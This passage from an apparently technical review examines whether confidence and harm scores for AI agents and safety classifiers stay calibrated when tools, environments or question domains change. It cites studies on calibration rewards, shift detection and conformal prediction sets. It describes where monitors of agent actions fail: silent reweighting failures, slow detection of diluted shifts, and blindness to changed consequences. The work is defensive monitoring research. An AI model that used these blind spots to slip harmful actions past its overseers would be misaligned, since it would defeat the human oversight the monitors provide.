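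The explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it. Search was tested only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, and the trained agents came from two different training methods. The measure also covers only wrong answers, so a general drop in confidence would look the same as better judgment. Even after learning to use code, the agent was almost 90% confident in its wrong answers.

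The direction of a change in confidence matters more for recalibration than its cause. Learning to search multiplied the odds of the average confidence by about five on HotpotQA, while learning to use code divided them by about five on AIME 2024. A correction fitted before the agent had either tool would be too weak for search and too strong for code. A developer could fit a separate shift for each tool, but an agent that uses both in the same task would need a correction for the combination.

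### Calibration rewards outside their training domain

To make the search agents less overconfident, Xuan and colleagues trained them with a new calibration reward. With stated confidence q and two positive weights,

reward for a correct answer = 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)

reward for a wrong answer = −β₂ × q²

Under the new reward, a correct answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never more than 0, whereas under RLCR both earn 0 at zero confidence. RLCR cut the 3-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on Natural Questions from 43.1% to 22.3%, apparently because it lacks this gap, while the new reward raised accuracy to 45.5%. The new reward is a proper scoring rule only if its two weights, β₁ and β₂, are equal. Otherwise, the agent maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence whose odds are β₁/β₂ times the true odds.

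The first transfer test used SimpleQA-verified, 1,000 factual questions from outside the training sets, with the same search engine.

| Agent | Accuracy: ordinary / new reward | ECE: ordinary / new reward | AUROC: ordinary / new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8% / 36.6% | 0.610 / 0.192 | 0.702 / 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% / 40.9% | 0.441 / 0.150 | 0.776 / 0.837 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2% / 41.8% | 0.287 / 0.106 | 0.874 / 0.929 |

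The higher AUROCs show that training did more than rescale the confidence. It is less clear how much better training worked than recalibration, because the comparison used a fixed temperature of 1.5 instead of one fitted on labeled answers. The rewarded agents' Brier scores were also almost identical to their ECEs (0.191 and 0.192 for the smallest agent), which would happen if the agents almost always stated a confidence close to 0 or 1. Such an agent can help spot bad answers, but its confidence scores do little to distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 2% risk.

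When Xuan and colleagues replaced the local search engine with a live web search service, the rewarded agents were still better calibrated than the ordinary ones, with similar accuracy. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a new tool. But the live service also raised the smallest ordinary agent's accuracy from 34.8% to 76.2%. That change alone would lower the ECE of an agent that always reported 95% confidence from 0.60 to 0.19, so only the comparison between agents using the same search service is informative.

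For the mathematics test, Xuan and colleagues trained a new agent with the reward and a code interpreter. The test therefore shows that the reward can work with another tool, but it doesn't measure transfer. ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 but was still above 0.5 on both harder AIME sets.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, tested transfer without tools. Their models state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. Training compares the first estimate with how often the model succeeds over several attempts at the question, and the second with whether that answer is right. The models were trained only on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table gives results for the second estimate, from models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters.

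| Questions | Accuracy: 7B / 30B | ECE, RLCR: 7B / 30B | ECE, CALIBER: 7B / 30B | AUROC, CALIBER: 7B / 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 78% / 82% | 0.092 / 0.029 | 0.028 / 0.022 | 0.806 / 0.797 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 38% / 58% | 0.149 / 0.130 | 0.093 / 0.025 | 0.585 / 0.731 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 63% / 57% | 0.161 / 0.144 | 0.082 / 0.111 | 0.809 / 0.857 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5% / 5% | 0.546 / 0.437 | 0.296 / 0.399 | 0.669 / 0.673 |

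The larger model's ECE of 0.025 on science questions is the best evidence here that calibration can hold when the subject changes. Calibration is worst on SimpleQA, which is also the case most like rare harm because only 5% of answers are right.

The base-rate formula would not have corrected the smaller model's confidence on SimpleQA. The model's ECE implies that its average confidence had already fallen from roughly 78% on mathematics to about 35% on SimpleQA's harder questions, though not by enough. Applying the formula to a confidence of 35%, using the full drop in success rate from 78% to 5%, would lower it to 0.8%, which is too low. The formula assumes that the distributions of the model's scores for right and wrong answers stay the same, and here both had changed.

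Good calibration on familiar questions is also weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the training targets of the two confidences, the 7-billion-parameter model's ECE improved slightly on mathematics, from 0.028 to 0.024, but worsened on SimpleQA, from 0.296 to 0.529. A developer who compared the two versions only on mathematics would have chosen the one with worse calibration on SimpleQA.

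### Noticing that something has changed

Outcomes arrive slowly, so some researchers monitor the scores instead. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compares the latest 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier with a fixed reference sample. The detector measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a threshold set on unshifted data.

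Leong tested four classifiers on five kinds of shift. In 86.8% of 800 trials, the alarm sounded after the shift began and did not sound on a matching stream with no shift. The average delay was about 40 prompts with the shorter window. The shifts were easy to detect because the streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones.

Shifts that affected only part of the traffic were much harder to detect. In a simulation with one classifier's scores, the detector caught 80% of shifts only when about 20% of the traffic changed, and it took 365 prompts to do so. A method that adds up small deviations over time caught a change in 4% of the traffic after 931 prompts. A mixture of harmless traffic also raised the false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%.

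A change in the rate of rare harm would be even harder to detect. If harmful actions go from 2% to 4% of the total and nothing else changes, the score distributions before and after the change differ by at most 0.02. Two samples of 100 scores from the same source typically differ by about 0.12 from chance alone. When the consequences of commands change but the commands don't, as with the missing backups, the scores stay the same, so a detector that uses only the scores can't detect the change.

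After an alarm, Leong tries to adapt a conformal method without new labels. The method gives each case a prediction set, which contains every label that has not been ruled out and is meant to include the true label 90% of the time. Leong trains a small classifier to tell old cases from new ones, then gives old cases that resemble the new ones more weight in setting the threshold.

For three of the four safety classifiers, the small classifier separated calibration cases from new ones perfectly. All the calibration cases then received the same minimum weight, so the weighting had almost no effect, and no error message appeared. Compressing the internal representations to 32 dimensions helped. On one set of jailbreaks, it raised the share of prediction sets containing the true label from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. All the calibration cases were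 harmless and all the new ones harmful, so these figures reflect a change in labels as well as a change in wording.

Recalibrating the scores by weighting old actions may not work at all for an unfamiliar tool. The tool's name alone distinguishes every new action from every old one, and if no old action resembles a refund, for example, weighting the old actions can't show how often refunds go wrong. Weighting also assumes that an action is as risky as before, which is false when its consequences have changed.

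Empty prediction sets can also be a sign that the data is unfamiliar. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) studied agents that classify network traffic as normal or as some kind of attack. On familiar traffic, about 4% of the prediction sets were empty. When Li ran the same fine-tuned models on traffic from another dataset, 96% to 100% of the sets were empty, and no set contained the true label. In one case, the model's top choice was still right 78% of the time.

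Prediction sets can come out empty with a new tool because the threshold reflects how confident the model was on familiar data. A small loss of confidence can exclude every label, including the right one. The empty sets give a warning within the first few cases, without anyone labelling the new cases, but a human then has to review almost everything. The warning is also not guaranteed, since a model that is confidently wrong about a new tool would produce normal-looking sets with one wrong label in each.

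### Refitting on fresh labels

The most direct fix is to label some new actions and refit the correction. Refitting on 100 examples helped Liu and colleagues' guard models, but many of those examples contained harmful text. If 1% of an agent's actions cause harm, 100 labeled actions will usually include at most one harmful one.

With so few harms, the developer should keep the old slope and refit only the shift. Fitting one shift for all actions amounts to the base-rate correction, but fitting a separate shift for each tool can also correct a tool whose scores are systematically too low. Ten harms per tool give each shift a standard error of about 0.3, and the developer would need roughly 1,000 labeled actions per tool to observe that many.

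Two methods reduce that number. The developer can label every action in the highest-scoring tenth and a random one in ten of the rest, giving each of those randomly chosen actions a weight of ten. This takes 190 labels instead of 1,000 and loses little precision if most harms score high. The developer can also average the new tool's estimated shift with the mean shift for earlier tools. Suppose the shifts for earlier tools had a standard deviation of 1, and four harms with the new tool give an estimate with a standard error of 0.5. The best weighted average then puts 80% of the weight on the new estimate and 20% on the earlier tools' mean.

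Learning the outcome of an action can take months if a user is slow to notice a deleted file, and no calculation shortens that wait. Running the actions in an isolated copy of the environment is faster, but the copy has to reproduce details such as a lack of backups.

| Response | Delay | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate correction | None if the rate is known, otherwise until harms appear | Enough outcomes to estimate one rate | New tools, changed consequences |
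| Watching the scores | About 40 prompts for an abrupt change, over 900 for a diluted one | False alarms on varied traffic | Changed consequences, small changes in rare harm |
| Reweighting old cases | An alarm plus a batch of new cases | Little computing, but it can fail silently | Tools unlike any old one, changed consequences |
| Empty prediction sets | Almost none | Human review of nearly every case | Confident errors |
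| Refitting on fresh labels | Until outcomes appear | Hundreds of labels or more for each tool | Harms too rare or too slow to label |

### Which approach carries over best

Scorers have kept their ranking ability in new settings more often than their calibration. A developer can therefore recalibrate a scorer that still ranks well by refitting its scale once labels from the new setting exist. Reusing an old correction unchanged is much riskier, as the guard-model study showed with temperatures fitted elsewhere.

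Calibration rewards have the best results on unfamiliar questions, but nobody has shown that they work as well for an agent's harm forecasts, and correcting those forecasts requires retraining the agent. Conformal control has no guarantee in a new setting. Li's agents failed by becoming too cautious, which is better than not being cautious enough, but the method does not ensure that agents will fail this way.

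Unlike the other methods, training on outcomes can teach a scorer to give the same command different scores on different systems. For example, a scorer trained on both harmful and harmless deletions can score the same deletion command differently depending on whether the system has backups, if its input includes that information. The scorer still needs training runs from several systems, and its scale may need refitting on the next one.

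Until labels arrive, it makes sense to send every action that uses a new tool to a human reviewer. The reviewers' verdicts could serve as provisional labels, although they are opinions about harm rather than observed outcomes.

### Holding out whole tools and environments

To test whether recalibration holds with new tools and environments, researchers would need roughly ten tools in five environments. They would train the scorer and fit the correction without some of the tools and environments, then test on familiar tools in new environments, new tools in familiar environments, and new tools in new environments. A random split of recorded actions can't test this, because the same tools and environments appear in both the training and test data. Researchers would run every action in an isolated copy of the environment, whatever the action's score.

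For each held-out tool and environment, evaluators would compare five versions of the score: raw, with the old correction, with the old correction adjusted to the true base rate, with a new shift fitted on 100 fresh labels, and with a new shift fitted on 1,000. They should report calibration, including the fitted slope and shift, log loss and the expected loss from the resulting decisions, separately from ranking, including AUROC within each tool and across all tools. If harm follows 5% of actions, 2,000 test actions per tool would give about 100 harms per tool. The error bars should come from resampling whole tools, because even 20,000 actions across ten tools give only ten examples of how well the score works on a new tool.

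If adjusting the scores to the true base rate restores calibration, a developer only needs to estimate that rate. If each tool needs its own shift but AUROC within each tool doesn't fall, a small set of labels per tool is enough. If AUROC within tools does fall, rescaling can't fix the scores, and the developer needs a better scorer.

The same command can cause different harm in a new environment, and a paired test is needed to check whether the scores reflect this. Researchers would run the command in two copies of a system that differ in one fact, such as whether backups exist. They would test each copy twice, once with that fact in the agent's history and once without it. Without the fact, the two histories are identical, so even a perfect scorer would give both copies the same score. If the score barely changes when the history shows that there are no backups, the scorer isn't using information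 it needs.
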